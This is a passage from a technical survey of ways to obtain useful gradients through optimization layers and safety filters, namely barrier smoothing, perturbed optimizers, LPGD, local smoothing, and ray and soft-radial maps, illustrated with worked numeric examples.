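Stopping the solver early smooths the layer's gradient but also makes its output less accurate. Tracy and Manchester (2024), in *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method*, smooth the gradient without this loss of accuracy. Their solver first finds an accurate solution, which the forward pass returns. It then raises the barrier parameter to a chosen value, finds the corresponding smoothed solution and computes the derivatives there.

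The relaxed point satisfies the usual KKT conditions, except that each multiplier times its slack equals μ instead of 0. Interior-point solvers need careful steps to bring μ down to zero, but a few ordinary Newton steps from an accurate solution are enough to reach the relaxed point. In the filter example with μ = 0.1, the forward pass would return 1 and the backward pass would use 0.077. Users can set the accuracy of the output and the amount of smoothing independently. Tracy and Manchester suggest a larger μ for feasible sets with very sharp corners, such as the tip of a triangle.

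Smoothing does not help if a network predicts constraints that no point can satisfy. For this case, Tracy and Manchester use an "elastic" program, which allows violations but penalizes them. This program always has a solution, and solving it with a specialized algorithm takes 5–20% longer than solving the original. However, the solution may violate the original constraints.

The relaxed point can also be hard to compute accurately in single precision, the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning. The standard linear system contains the ratio of each slack to its multiplier. As the solver converges, this ratio approaches zero for active constraints and grows without limit for inactive ones. Double precision usually copes with the resulting matrix, but single precision may give inaccurate gradients or overflow. Arrizabalaga, Tracy and Manchester (2026), in *A Differentiable Interior-Point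 Method in Single Precision*, avoid these ratios by computing both quantities from one new variable v:

multiplier = b(v), slack = b(−v), where b(v) = ½(v + √(v² + 4μ))

The product of the two is always μ, so the solver never has to enforce this condition separately. The derivative of b lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the entries of the new linear system bounded. For the filter, v is u − 1, the amount by which the proposal exceeds the limit. When μ is zero, b(v) becomes max(v, 0) and the kink returns.

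### Smoothing a model predictive controller

A model predictive controller solves an optimization problem at every time step, and this problem is often nonconvex with curved constraints. In *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Frey, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025) smooth it by solving a series of quadratic programs in which the barrier parameter approaches a positive target τ instead of zero.

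If the original solution satisfies LICQ, the second-order condition and strict complementarity, the error in the smoothed solution is at most proportional to τ for small enough τ. If only strict complementarity fails, the smoothed solution still has a derivative under a stronger curvature condition. The error can then be much larger, as in the filter, where it was √μ at u = 1.

Frey and colleagues illustrate this with a controller that plans 50 steps for a system with four state variables. The first planned action has pronounced kinks wherever the active set changes, and a larger τ smooths both the kinks and the jumps in the derivative.

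In this example, the gradient can also be wrong for a reason that smoothing would not fix. Many nonlinear solvers approximate the problem's second derivatives because this takes less computation and makes the solver more stable. They can still find the right solution, but the formula for the gradient uses the exact second derivatives, and reusing the approximation there gave results that were "completely off". Frey and colleagues therefore use one solver to find the solution and another, with exact second derivatives, to differentiate it.

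Frey and colleagues' implementation solved and differentiated 128 control problems in 21 milliseconds, compared with 102 for mpc.pytorch and 329 for CVXPYgen. With tighter control limits, it took 23 milliseconds, while the other two took more than a second. These timings are evidence that the software is fast, but they do not show that smoothed gradients train better controllers. Frey and colleagues leave a comparison with conservative Jacobians during training to future work.

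### Averaging over random perturbations

Another way to smooth a solution is to add random noise to the objective and average the results. A layer built in this way is called a perturbed optimizer. If x(c) is the solution for costs c, and Z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, the smoothed solution is

x_σ(c) = E[x(c + σZ)]

In the two-item problem, x₁ becomes the probability that the first item is cheaper after the noise:

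x₁ = Φ((c₂ − c₁)/(σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With costs of 3 and 5 and σ = 1, the first item receives 0.92 of the unit on average, and the derivative with respect to c₁ is about −0.104.

Changing c shifts the distribution of the noisy costs. Differentiating that distribution, instead of the solution, gives

∂x_σ/∂c = E[x(c + σZ) Zᵀ]/σ

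This formula requires neither a derivative of the solver nor a KKT system, so it works with any solver, including one for integer programs. To estimate the expectation, training draws several random vectors, solves the problem once for each, and averages.

The estimate can be very noisy. In the example with σ = 1, the standard deviation of a single draw is almost nine times the derivative, so reducing the standard error to 10% of the derivative takes about 7,500 solves. Subtracting the unperturbed solution x(c) from each perturbed solution leaves the estimate's average unchanged, because Z has mean zero, and cuts the number of solves to about 1,600. These solves can run in parallel, but they provide one entry of the Jacobian at that accuracy for one training sample. When training a model, one would use rougher estimates and rely on averaging over many samples and steps.

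Reducing the noise brings the smoothed problem closer to the original but makes its derivative harder to estimate. At σ = 0.5, the first item receives 0.998 of the unit, close to the exact solution, but the derivative falls to about −0.010. Even with the subtraction, estimating it to within 10% takes about 47,000 solves, because the noise rarely changes which item is cheaper.

For the filter with a limit of 1, adding noise to the objective is equivalent to adding noise to the proposal. The derivative of the average output is then the probability that a noisy proposal falls below the limit. As with exploration noise, this probability becomes negligible when the proposal is far above the limit. The tails of a normal distribution shrink much faster than the barrier's gradient, μ/λ², so a perturbed optimizer gives a far weaker gradient than a barrier once the proposal is many standard deviations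 above the limit.

### Regularizing only where the derivative fails

Adding a barrier or random noise changes the derivative everywhere, even where the exact derivative exists. In *Differentiable by Design Nonlinear Optimization and its application to Model Predictive Control*, Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros (2025) aim to obtain a derivative at degenerate solutions while disturbing other solutions as little as possible.

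Smoothing starts from the solution x̄ that the solver returned and adds a penalty, (ρ/2)‖x − x̄‖², for moving away from it. It also allows each constraint to shift by ρ times the change in its multiplier. At the current inputs, the penalty and the shifts are zero, so x̄ remains a solution. If the inputs change and the original problem has several solutions nearby, the penalty selects the one closest to x̄. The software can differentiate the modified problem without having to solve it.

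In the linear system for the derivatives, the original version of the method adds ρ times the identity to Q and replaces the zero lower right block with −ρ times the identity. It also adds a small term for the inactive constraints. For small enough ρ, the matrix is invertible even if constraints repeat or a free direction has no curvature. The method requires only that x̄ have multipliers. If the original solution satisfies LICQ, strict complementarity and the curvature condition, the relative error of the new derivative is at most proportional to ρ, so the new derivative approaches the exact one as ρ shrinks.

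For the filter at u = 2, this system gives a derivative of ρ/(1 + ρ + ρ²), which is about 0.00001 at ρ = 10⁻⁵. A revised version of the method applies the penalty only along free directions without curvature and lets the constraints shift only where their gradients are dependent. If LICQ and the strong curvature condition hold, the derivative is exact for any positive ρ, and the filter's derivative is again 0. In this form, differentiable-by-design optimization addresses degeneracy but does not solve the zero-gradient problem.

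At a degenerate solution, the derivative may grow without limit as ρ shrinks. In the two-item problem with equal costs and the solution (0.5, 0.5), the derivative is −1/(2ρ), or −50,000 at ρ = 10⁻⁵. A quadratic term with γ = ρ gives the same slope. Zuliani and colleagues prove that the derivative of the solution and multipliers stays bounded exactly when the original linear system has a solution. For the tie, that system has a solution only if both costs change by the same amount.

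A huge derivative is useful only over a tiny range of inputs. The accuracy guarantee covers input changes up to a size proportional to ρ², so the researchers recommend choosing ρ large enough for the steps that training will take. They demonstrate this limit by minimizing the nonconvex function x⁴ − x² − θx for x between −0.75 and 0.75. For small θ there are two local minima. As θ rises to about 0.544, the left one moves toward −0.41 and then vanishes, so a solver that was following it must jump to the upper bound, 0.75. The regularization shifts the value of θ at which the solver jumps by an amount proportional to ρ², but it doesn't remove the jump.

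### The car experiment

The main control experiment plans the fastest route for a car that starts at rest and must stop at a target position. The parameter θ scales the throttle limit. The solution fails the curvature condition, so it has no classical derivative. Zuliani and colleagues computed a derivative with the original method at ρ = 10⁻⁵ and compared it with a reference derivative from finite differences, which they obtained by changing θ slightly and solving again from the previous solution. The relative error was about 6%. Solving the singular system by least squares instead gave an error more than 1,000 times the size of the reference derivative, and CasADi's built-in derivative function failed.

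The computed derivative also predicted the new route almost perfectly when the throttle limit was raised by 15%, but only if the solver started from the old solution. Without that starting point, the solver found a different local minimum. The derivative therefore describes how a particular solver follows a particular solution, and it is the right derivative for training only if each new solve starts from the previous solution.

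In another test, a predictive controller ran for 200 time steps, and the method computed how a model parameter affected the whole trajectory. The relative error was about 7% with ρ = 0 and below 1% for ρ between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. A suitable ρ was found without testing the whole run, by comparing the derivatives at several values with finite differences on a single control problem. Both experiments support the accuracy of the derivatives, but neither used them to train a controller.

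### Which problem does the gradient describe?

The main objection to smoothing is that training improves a model that nobody intends to use. Suppose the true costs in the two-item problem are 3 and 5, the network predicts them correctly, and γ = 4. The smoothed layer gives a quarter of the unit to the more expensive item, so the regret is 0.5. Training can remove this regret by increasing the predicted cost difference from 2 to 4, at which point the gradient vanishes. An exact solver would have made the right decision with the original predictions, so training has made the predictions worse without improving the final decision.

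Proponents of smoothing reply that the exact derivative is no better at such points, because it is zero whether the chosen item is right or wrong, whereas the smoothed gradient at least depends on which item is truly cheaper. They can also reduce the error by lowering μ or γ, though regret may then become flat again over most of its range. With a relaxed point, the forward pass still solves the original problem exactly.

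That last answer is sound for the output, but the update is no longer the gradient of the loss reported during training. In the filter example with an output of 1, the reported loss is flat, so the relaxed gradient can move the proposal for many steps before the loss changes. This helps if the best action is inside the feasible set, because the proposal moves toward the limit and eventually crosses it.

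If the best action is outside the filter's limit, the relaxed gradient keeps moving the proposal in the wrong direction. Suppose the limit is 1 and the unconstrained optimum is 1.5, so an output of 1 is already the best safe action. The exact gradient is zero, and training correctly stops. The relaxed gradient pushes the proposal farther out at every step. With μ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, a proposal that starts at 2 reaches about 6.3 after 10,000 steps, while the output stays at 1. Over those steps, the relaxed derivative falls from 0.077 to about 0.0036. If the best action later moves inside the limit, training will therefore correct the policy much more slowly.

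## The case for a substitute derivative

Tracy and Manchester kept the solver's output exact and smoothed only the gradient. A more radical option is to train with a direction that is the derivative of neither the original problem nor a smoothed one. Even a smoothed problem can have a zero gradient, as *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) illustrates for smoothing with a quadratic term. For training, it can be more useful to know which larger change to the layer's inputs would improve the decision.

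Substitute derivatives are older than optimization layers. The straight-through estimator runs a step function in the forward pass and treats it as the identity in the backward pass. Physics simulators use similar methods. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) describes a method that leaves the simulated motion unchanged but, when computing gradients, adds artificial forces between objects that are not touching. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an option in the simulator Nimble that replaces the true derivative at some contacts, including ones where that derivative is zero.

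### Solve, perturb, solve again

Paulus, Martius and Musil (2024), in *LPGD*, developed a general method of this kind, Lagrangian Proximal Gradient Descent. It works for problems whose objective contains a linear cost c·x:

1. The forward pass solves the problem with the predicted costs c and returns the solution x*.
2. The backward pass receives the loss gradient ∇ℓ at x* and changes the costs to c + τ∇ℓ, where τ is a positive number.
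3. The same solver, starting from x*, finds the solution x̃ for the new costs.
4. The backward pass returns (x̃ − x*)/τ as the gradient with respect to c.

The added term penalizes the parts of the decision that raise the loss, so x̃ tends to have a lower loss than x*. If the network also predicts constraints, LPGD takes the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the constraint parameters at both solutions and divides the difference between the two gradients by τ. LPGD needs one extra solve, while ordinary finite differences need one for each input.

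In the linear two-plant problem, the predicted unit costs are 20 and 30, the true ones are 35 and 30, and the plan produces all 100 units at the first plant. The loss is the true cost of the plan, so its gradient with respect to the plan is (35, 30). LPGD adds τ times this gradient to the predicted costs. With τ = 4, the new costs are 160 and 150, and the second solve moves 80 units to the second plant. The returned gradient is (−80, 80)/4 = (−20, 20). Three steps of size 0.1 change the predictions to (22, 28), (24, 26) and then (26, 24), which gives the best plan and removes the regret of 400. The exact derivative is zero at every step.

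For a linear loss like this one, LPGD is gradient descent on a function called an envelope:

ℓ_τ(c) = the minimum over feasible x of ℓ(x) + (c·x − c·x*)/τ

The second term penalizes x for costing more than x* under the predictions. The true loss is 3,500 whenever the first plant looks cheaper and 3,100 whenever the second does. With τ = 4, the envelope rises steadily from 3,100 when the predicted costs are equal to 3,500 when the first plant looks 20 cheaper, then stays flat. LPGD thus replaces the jump with a ramp whose width is proportional to τ. If τ were below 2, the initial predictions would be on the flat part and the gradient would still be zero. The ramp also ends as soon as the plan is right, so training stops at predictions just past the tie, where a small error could reverse the decision.

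### Small and large perturbations

As τ approaches zero, the LPGD update approaches the true gradient wherever the solution is differentiable, so a small τ reproduces the exact derivative, including its unhelpful zeros. With a large τ, the second solution can leave the constraints that were active at the first.

For a projection P, the proposal u enters the costs as −u, so LPGD returns this gradient with respect to u:

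(P(u) − P(u − τ∇ℓ))/τ

With a limit of 1, a proposal of 2 and a best action of 0, the filter outputs 1. If the loss is half the squared distance from the best action, its gradient at that output is 1. LPGD returns a gradient of zero for τ up to 1 and 1 − 1/τ for larger τ, which gives 0.75 at τ = 4. The barrier with μ = 0.1 gave only 0.077. If the best action is instead 1.5, outside the limit, LPGD's second solve starts from a larger proposal and returns 1 again. The gradient is then zero for every τ, so LPGD avoids the outward drift of the relaxed gradient.

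When τ is very large, the predicted costs hardly matter, and the second solve returns the feasible point that minimizes ∇ℓ·x. This point may be so far from x* that ∇ℓ no longer describes the loss well there. Paulus and colleagues therefore allow an extra term, ‖x − x*‖²/(2ρ), in the second problem. In the limit of large τ, its solution is P(x* − ρ∇ℓ), an ordinary projected gradient step on the decision. The update then moves the predictions to make this improved decision optimal.

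Two earlier methods for linear programs fit this framework. Blackbox Backpropagation (Vlastelica et al., 2020) uses the same update as the two-plant calculation. Identity with Projection (Sahoo et al., 2023) avoids the second solve. Because raising an item's cost normally reduces its share, it treats the solver as the negative of the identity and returns −∇ℓ. LPGD approaches a closely related update when τ is very large and ρ is very small.

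In the two-plant problem, the identity method returns (−35, −30). Adding the same amount to both costs never changes the plan, so the method can subtract the average of the two entries and return (−2.5, 2.5). This update points in the same direction as LPGD's, but it doesn't change once the plan is right, so the gap between the predicted costs keeps growing unless the model normalizes them. LPGD's framework reproduces the gradients of some surrogate losses.

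### Did larger perturbations train better models?

Researchers had mostly used such updates where the true derivative was zero, or had made τ tiny to approximate a useful derivative. Paulus and colleagues asked whether a larger τ could also help where a useful derivative exists. On a version of Amos and Kolter's Sudoku task, LPGD reached a lower final loss than gradient descent. It also took less time, because the second solve could start from the first solution. In a second task, they tuned a trading policy that solves a convex problem at each step. The best LPGD run improved on the untuned policy by 35%, and the best gradient descent run improved on it by 23%.

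The trading policy's results depended strongly on τ. LPGD was unstable at τ = 0.1, matched gradient descent at 1 and did best at 100. At 1,000, some perturbed problems had no feasible solution, which ended the run. Gradient descent may not always have used a true gradient, because the software returns a heuristic value when a cone program is degenerate. But LPGD approximates the true gradient at τ = 1 and only matched gradient descent there, so its gain at 100 probably came from the larger perturbation.

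Later work has mostly returned to the true gradient. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* also solves a perturbed problem, but it fixes the active set first, so even a large perturbation cannot release a constraint. In its experiments, LPGD did not converge on a synthetic task or on Sudoku at the solver tolerance of 10⁻⁴ that Paulus and colleagues had used. The paper's method, FFOLayer, still did better when the tolerances were equal, which the paper attributes to its guarantee on the accuracy of the gradient. Tolerance also matters in LPGD's own theory, where a solver error of ε can change the update by an amount proportional to ε/τ.

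LPGD beat the exact gradient in one Sudoku result, but a near-exact gradient beat LPGD in the other, so there is little evidence for large perturbations where exact derivatives are informative. *Fully First-Order Optimization for Implicit Multilevel Compositions via Recursive Perturbations* (2026) extends perturbed solves to chains of nested problems and treats the effect of a finite perturbation as a bias to be measured. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* goes further by discarding the part of the prediction error that is normal to the active constraints, on the grounds that it is irrelevant to the decision. That is true for small changes, but a larger change in the same direction may release a constraint.

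### Replacing the feasible set with a ball

In 2023, Veviurko and colleagues proposed a substitute derivative that needs no second solve. To simplify the forward pass, they have the network output a point u instead of the objective's parameters, and the layer returns the feasible decision x closest to u. The layer can return any feasible decision, and the network predicts only one number per decision variable. The layer is now a projection, but its exact Jacobian still zeroes the gradient along some directions.

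Local smoothing then changes the backward pass. It replaces the feasible set with a ball that touches the solution x and has its center on the line through u and x, on the far side of x from u. A ball has only one normal at each point of its surface, here d = u − x. The substitute Jacobian is

S = I − ddᵀ/‖d‖²

The substitute derivative removes one direction from the gradient, no matter how many constraints are active. The exact Jacobian of the projection onto a ball would also shrink the other directions by a common factor, but this would change only the size of a sample's gradient.

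The exact Jacobian was zero at the corner (1, 1), where both components are limited to 1 and the proposal is (2, 2). Suppose the unconstrained optimum is (3, 0.5), so the gradient of the value is (2, −0.5). Since d = (1, 1), S turns this gradient into (1.25, −1.25). Training lowers the second component of the proposal until it falls below 1 and the second limit no longer binds. The output then moves along the boundary to the best safe action, (1, 0.5).

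If the optimum is (0, 0.5) instead, the gradient is (−1, −0.5) and S passes on (−0.25, 0.25). With small steps, the proposal circles the corner until the first limit is no longer active, and the output then moves to (0, 1). By then the second component of the proposal has risen to about 2.4. Only one constraint is still active, and S removes the gradient component along its normal, just as the exact Jacobian does, so training stalls half a unit from the best action.

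Veviurko and colleagues prove that local smoothing does no immediate harm. Let g be the gradient of the true objective at x. For small enough t > 0, their theorem states

f(x(u + tSg), w) ≥ f(x(u), w)

The exact Jacobian J maps every active normal to zero, so it maps d to zero too, because d is a combination of them. Therefore JS = J, and the objective changes at the rate gᵀJSg = gᵀJg. This rate cannot be negative, because J is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. If the rate is zero, the solution does not move.

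The theorem guarantees little. The same calculation shows that, to first order, the substitute improves the objective exactly as fast as the true gradient does. The extra directions can help only later, by moving the proposal to a point where a constraint no longer binds. The identity matrix also satisfies the theorem, since gᵀJIg = gᵀJg. The guarantee applies to one sample and a small, direct change to its proposal, whereas training changes weights that affect many proposals.

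### A penalty on the distance to the feasible set

To recover the one direction that local smoothing removes, Veviurko and colleagues add a penalty that Chen and colleagues had introduced in 2021:

p(u) = α‖x − u‖²

Here α is a positive weight. Since x depends on u, the chain rule gives

∇p = 2α(I − J)ᵀ(u − x)

The KKT conditions of a projection give u − x = Aᵀλ, where the rows of A are the active normals and λ holds their multipliers. J is symmetric and sends every active normal to zero, so the term with J vanishes:

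∇p = 2α(u − x) = 2αAᵀλ

The penalty's gradient lies entirely in the directions that J removes, and each active constraint contributes to it in proportion to its multiplier. The gradient formula 2α(u − x) also holds at degenerate points, because the squared distance to a convex set is differentiable everywhere.

In the stalled example, the proposal is about (0, 2.4) and the output is (0, 1), so the penalty lowers the proposal's second component toward 1. With α = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, each step removes 2% of the remaining distance, so plain gradient descent at these settings never crosses the boundary on this sample alone. Crossing requires a larger or adaptive step, or an update from another sample. Once the proposal is inside, the penalty is zero and the task gradient can move it to the best action.

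The penalty depends only on u − x, not on the task objective, so it pulls toward the boundary with the same strength whether the best decision is x itself or a point deep inside the feasible set. This is often harmless, because moving a single proposal along d toward x leaves x unchanged. It can even stop proposals from drifting far outside the feasible set. But if the same weights control several outputs, pulling one proposal inward can make another decision worse. Reinforcement learning researchers have since tried the penalty with safety filters.

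### The portfolio experiments

Veviurko and colleagues tested the combined method on a portfolio task that divides a budget among 50 stocks, using market data from 2014 to 2017. The objective was the return minus λ times a risk term, with λ between 0 and 2. Across four random seeds, smoothing had lower regret at every λ than training on prediction error, exact differentiation of the true problem, and exact differentiation of the projection. The penalty was off for λ = 0 and 0.1, so smoothing alone accounts for the gain over the exact projection at those values. For larger λ, the penalty was on, so the results combine both effects.

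A second version replaced the objective with −log Σ exp(−pᵢxᵢ), where pᵢ is the return on stock i and xᵢ is the amount invested in it. This tested whether the projection also works when the true objective is not quadratic.

| Method | Test regret | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative of the true problem | 0.834 ± 0.120 | 7,965 s |
| Quadratic approximation (projection) | 0.506 ± 0.009 | 762 s |
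| Quadratic approximation with smoothing | 0.438 ± 0.009 | 801 s |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the true problem with a projection, which does not by itself restore any of the lost gradient directions. Smoothing reduced regret by a further 13% with little extra computation.

On linear portfolio, power-flow and knapsack problems, the smoothed method performed about as well as perturbed optimizers, Identity with Projection and an established surrogate loss. It clearly outperformed them on the portfolio problem with λ = 0.1, but this is less surprising because the other methods were designed for linear objectives.

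### Can a substitute settle at the wrong point?

One objection is that a substitute may not be the gradient of any function, so nothing guarantees that training makes progress. For example, suppose a filter maps u to x by capping the first coordinate at 1, the loss is x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², and the backward pass treats the filter as the identity. For u₁ > 1, the output is (1, u₂) and the backward pass returns (2 + u₂, 1 + 2u₂). The derivative of the first entry with respect to u₂ is 1, and the derivative of the second with respect to u₁ is 0. These would be equal if the result were a gradient, so convergence proofs that assume a gradient do not apply.

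LPGD is only partly exposed to this objection. It descends a fixed envelope when the loss is linear, but with a curved loss it uses the loss's tangent at the current solution, so the envelope changes as the solution moves, as Paulus and colleagues point out. Shu and colleagues describe a similar problem in physics simulation. If a simulator's backward equations are derived separately from its forward steps, the result need not be the gradient of any objective. They cite work on neural networks defined by differential equations, where such inconsistent gradients could make training diverge.

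But a substitute can lead to the wrong point even when it is the gradient of some function. Suppose a policy has one weight θ and proposes the action (θ, θ), a filter caps the first component at 1, and the best action is (0, 2.5). The loss is half the squared distance from that action. For θ above 1, the output is (1, θ), so the best weight is 2.5, with a loss of 0.5. Starting from θ = 2, descent with the exact gradient reaches 2.5, because only the second component changes with θ. The identity substitute ignores the cap, so it includes a term that pushes θ down to reduce the first component, even though the output there stays at 1. This term cancels the one from the second component at θ = 1.5, where descent settles, and the loss rises from 0.625 to 1.

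With this loss, the identity substitute is the gradient of a convex function of the proposal, but that function's minimum along the line (θ, θ) is in the wrong place. LPGD with τ = 4 settles at about 1.67. Adding the distance penalty with α = 0.1 to the exact gradient moves the final weight from 2.5 to 2.25. Local smoothing without the penalty would reach 2.5 here, because its Jacobian is exact when only one constraint is active. With several active constraints, local smoothing can fail as the identity does.

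The identity substitute works for the earlier policy with proposals θs, which the exact gradient left stuck at θ = 3. With the same squared-distance loss, the substitute lowers θ to the best weight, 0.4, where the policy takes the best action in both states. Both loss gradients are zero there, so the updates stop. The policy that proposes (θ, θ) can never reach its best action, so it has to trade one component against the other, and the substitute gets that trade wrong. This suggests that the substitute is riskiest when a model is too limited to make a good decision for every sample.

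Lowering τ can correct such an error, because it turns LPGD's update back into the exact gradient. In the example where LPGD settled at θ = 1.67, reducing τ below about 0.67 removes the false pull from the first component, and θ then rises to 2.5. Paulus and colleagues suggest adapting τ automatically during training as future work.

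## The case for replacing projection with a one-to-one map

Exact, smoothed and substitute derivatives can all leave the projection in place in the forward pass. Another view is that the projection itself causes the gradient failures, because it maps many proposals to the same safe action. The remedy would then be to replace it with a one-to-one map into the safe set, so that no two proposals lead to the same action.

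The drawback of a one-to-one map is that it has to alter some safe actions. If it left them all unchanged, they would take up every possible output, and any unsafe proposal would have to share an output with a safe one.

For training, the map's Jacobian must also have full rank, so that backpropagation never turns a nonzero loss gradient into zero. Being one-to-one does not guarantee this. For example, the function u³ is one-to-one, but its derivative at 0 is zero.

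### Scaling along rays

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, proposed the ray mask, which pulls every action toward the center c of the safe set. Draw a ray from c through the proposal a. Let d_safe be the distance along this ray from c to the boundary of the safe set, and d_all the distance to the boundary of the action space, the full range of actions that the policy may propose. The mask returns

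g(a) = c + (d_safe/d_all)(a − c)

Suppose actions range from −3 to 3 and are safe between −1 and 1. The mask divides every proposal by 3, so 2 becomes 0.67 and the derivative is ⅓ everywhere. If the best action is 0, gradient descent reaches it from a proposal of 2, where a projection would have stalled. With the same ranges in two dimensions, the mask maps the proposal (2, 2) to (0.67, 0.67) and its Jacobian is ⅓ times the identity, whereas the projection maps (2, 2) to the corner (1, 1) and its Jacobian there is zero. The drawback is that the mask also changes proposals that were already safe. It turns 0.9 into 0.3, and the policy has to propose 2.7 to get 0.9.

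Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, had already built a map of this kind for controlling the frequency of a power grid. Their network outputs a vector v whose components lie between −1 and 1. For a bounded safe set described by Fᵢ·w ≤ gᵢ, with 0 in its interior, they define the gauge

γ(v) = the largest of the ratios Fᵢ·v/gᵢ

γ(v) is the factor by which the safe set would have to be scaled to have v on its boundary. The gauge map multiplies v by ‖v‖∞/γ(v), where ‖v‖∞ is the size of v's largest component. This is the ray mask with its center at zero and the box as its action space, because the distance from zero along the ray through v is ‖v‖/γ(v) to the boundary of the safe set and ‖v‖/‖v‖∞ to the boundary of the box. Computing the map takes a few divisions and no solver.

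In the two-motor example, the budget is u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 and each setting lies between −1 and 1. For the proposal (0.9, 0.7), the budget gives the largest ratio, 1.6, so the map multiplies the proposal by 0.9/1.6 and returns about (0.51, 0.39). The total is 0.9, slightly under the budget. Near this proposal, the total output equals the larger proposed setting. A loss gradient of (1, 1) with respect to the outputs therefore becomes (1, 0) with respect to the proposal, and a descent step lowers the first motor's proposed setting. The projection would have removed this gradient completely. The map also changes the safe proposal (0.2, 0.3), which the projection would have returned unchanged, to (0.12, 0.18).

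### Why the Jacobian has full rank

A ray map changes how far an action is from the center but not its direction. Let t be the proposal's distance from the center and R the output's distance. A small step along the ray moves the output along the same ray at the rate R′, the derivative of R with respect to t. A small step sideways turns the output through the same angle as the proposal, so the sideways movement is scaled by R/t. The output may also move along the ray, if the boundary is nearer in the new direction, but this does not affect the determinant of the Jacobian, which in n dimensions is

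R′ · (R/t)ⁿ⁻¹

The determinant is positive whenever R increases with t. For the ray mask, both factors equal d_safe/d_all, so the determinant is that ratio to the power n. In the motor example it is (0.9/1.6)² ≈ 0.32, while the projection's determinant is zero.

When the safe set and the action space are balls with the same center, the mask multiplies the whole action by one constant, so it shrinks the gradient equally in every direction in the policy's own coordinates. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, concludes that the mask weakens the gradient only along the ray in this case. That conclusion holds in the spherical coordinates used in the proof, where the mask leaves the angles unchanged. The difference does not affect the full-rank result.

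### The ray mask with random exploration

With a stochastic policy, the usual gradient estimate has the same form with or without the mask. Stolz and colleagues show that the masked action's log-probability differs from the proposal's only by a term that does not depend on the weights. But the samples carry more information with the mask than with projection. For proposals with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2, projection with a limit of 1 turns almost every sample into the same action. The mask that divides by 3 turns them into actions with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.067, so different samples can still lead to different returns.

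Stolz and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on four tasks with ten random seeds each. In the hardest task, a simulated walker with six motors must keep the length of its action vector below a limit that rules out about 92% of the action space. The ray mask reached an average return of 1,942, compared with 235 for a method that replaces each forbidden action with a random allowed one. Plain PPO reached 1, because every violation ended the episode. On a flying task with two rotors, random replacement did as well as the mask (−0.25 and −0.26).

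These experiments did not include a projection, so they do not show that merging proposals was the problem. A second mask in the same paper suggests that a map can merge inputs without losing gradients. It describes the safe set as the points c + Gβ, with every component of β between −1 and 1, and lets the policy choose β. For the walker, β has 36 components and the action only six, so many choices of β give the same action. But G has full row rank, so if the loss gradient v with respect to the action is nonzero, the gradient with respect to β, Gᵀv, is also nonzero. This mask did best on a navigation task, with an average return of 19, compared with −20 for the ray mask.

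### Soft-Radial Projection

The ray mask requires a bounded action space. Schneider and Kuhn designed the map in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* for networks whose output u can be any vector. It starts from an anchor u₀ inside the feasible set. A hard radial projection q(u) leaves feasible points where they are and moves any other point along its ray to the boundary. The soft version then pulls the result back toward the anchor:

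p(u) = u₀ + r(‖u − u₀‖²)(q(u) − u₀)

The function r starts at a positive value ε and rises toward 1 without reaching it. One of the three forms in the paper is

r(ρ) = ε + (1 − ε)ρ/(ρ + k)

with a scale k > 0. The hard projection alone would merge all outside points on the same ray. The factor r separates them again, because a point farther out gets a larger factor and ends up closer to the boundary.

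Schneider and Kuhn prove that p is a homeomorphism between the whole space and the interior of the feasible set, which means it is one-to-one, reaches every interior point, and is continuous in both directions. They also prove that its Jacobian is invertible wherever it exists, which is almost everywhere. The points where it does not exist include the boundary of the feasible set, where the derivative along the ray jumps.

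For a convex loss and a single sample, these results rule out the trap that the projection created at (2, 0.5). A homeomorphism maps neighborhoods to neighborhoods, so a local minimum of the loss as a function of u corresponds to a local minimum over the interior of the feasible set, and for a convex loss every such minimum is global. Neither an exact derivative of the projection nor a better optimizer could provide this guarantee. However, it doesn't extend from u to the network's weights, because the same weights must work for many samples at once.

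### Full rank does not mean a large gradient

Let the feasible set run from −1 to 1, with the anchor at 0, ε = 0.05 and k = 1. The formula gives these values:

| Proposal | Output | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.0019 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.0000019 |

The derivative is never zero, but beyond the boundary it falls roughly as the inverse cube of the distance, while the log barrier's derivative fell only as the inverse square. With a best action of 0, a loss of half the squared distance from it, and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent takes about 55 steps to bring a proposal from 2 back to the limit, about 20,000 from 11, and more than 100 million from 101. The paper's other two forms of r approach 1 exponentially fast. With the same settings, the exponential form has a derivative of about 10⁻⁴² at a proposal of 10, which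 is zero for practical purposes. A larger k slows this decay, and Schneider and Kuhn tuned k between 0.5 and 10 in their main experiments.

For any choice of r, the derivative must become arbitrarily small somewhere along a ray that meets the boundary, because the output can move only a finite distance along that ray while the proposal can move without limit. Schneider and Kuhn prove a version of this for the unit ball, where the gradient can approach zero while the loss stays far from its best value.

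This argument doesn't apply to the ray mask, because its action space is bounded, but the network's output must then stay inside that space. Tabas and Zhang use a sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent to keep it there. The derivative of the hyperbolic tangent at 3 is about 0.01, so the gradient shrinks in that function instead of in the mask. The mask itself also weakens gradients if the safe set is small. When the safe set spans one hundredth of the action space along every ray, the mask passes back only one hundredth of the gradient. Adam's adaptive step sizes can compensate for a uniform reduction, but not for one that mainly affects distant or tightly constrained samples.

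### When the best point is on the boundary

Soft-Radial Projection never returns a boundary point. If the best decision is on the boundary, the network can only approach it by making its output ever larger. Weight decay and clipping limit how far it can go. Suppose that u stays within a distance M of the anchor, that the best decision is on the boundary at a distance D ≤ M from the anchor, and that the loss changes by at most L per unit of movement. Schneider and Kuhn prove that the restriction to M raises the best achievable loss by at most

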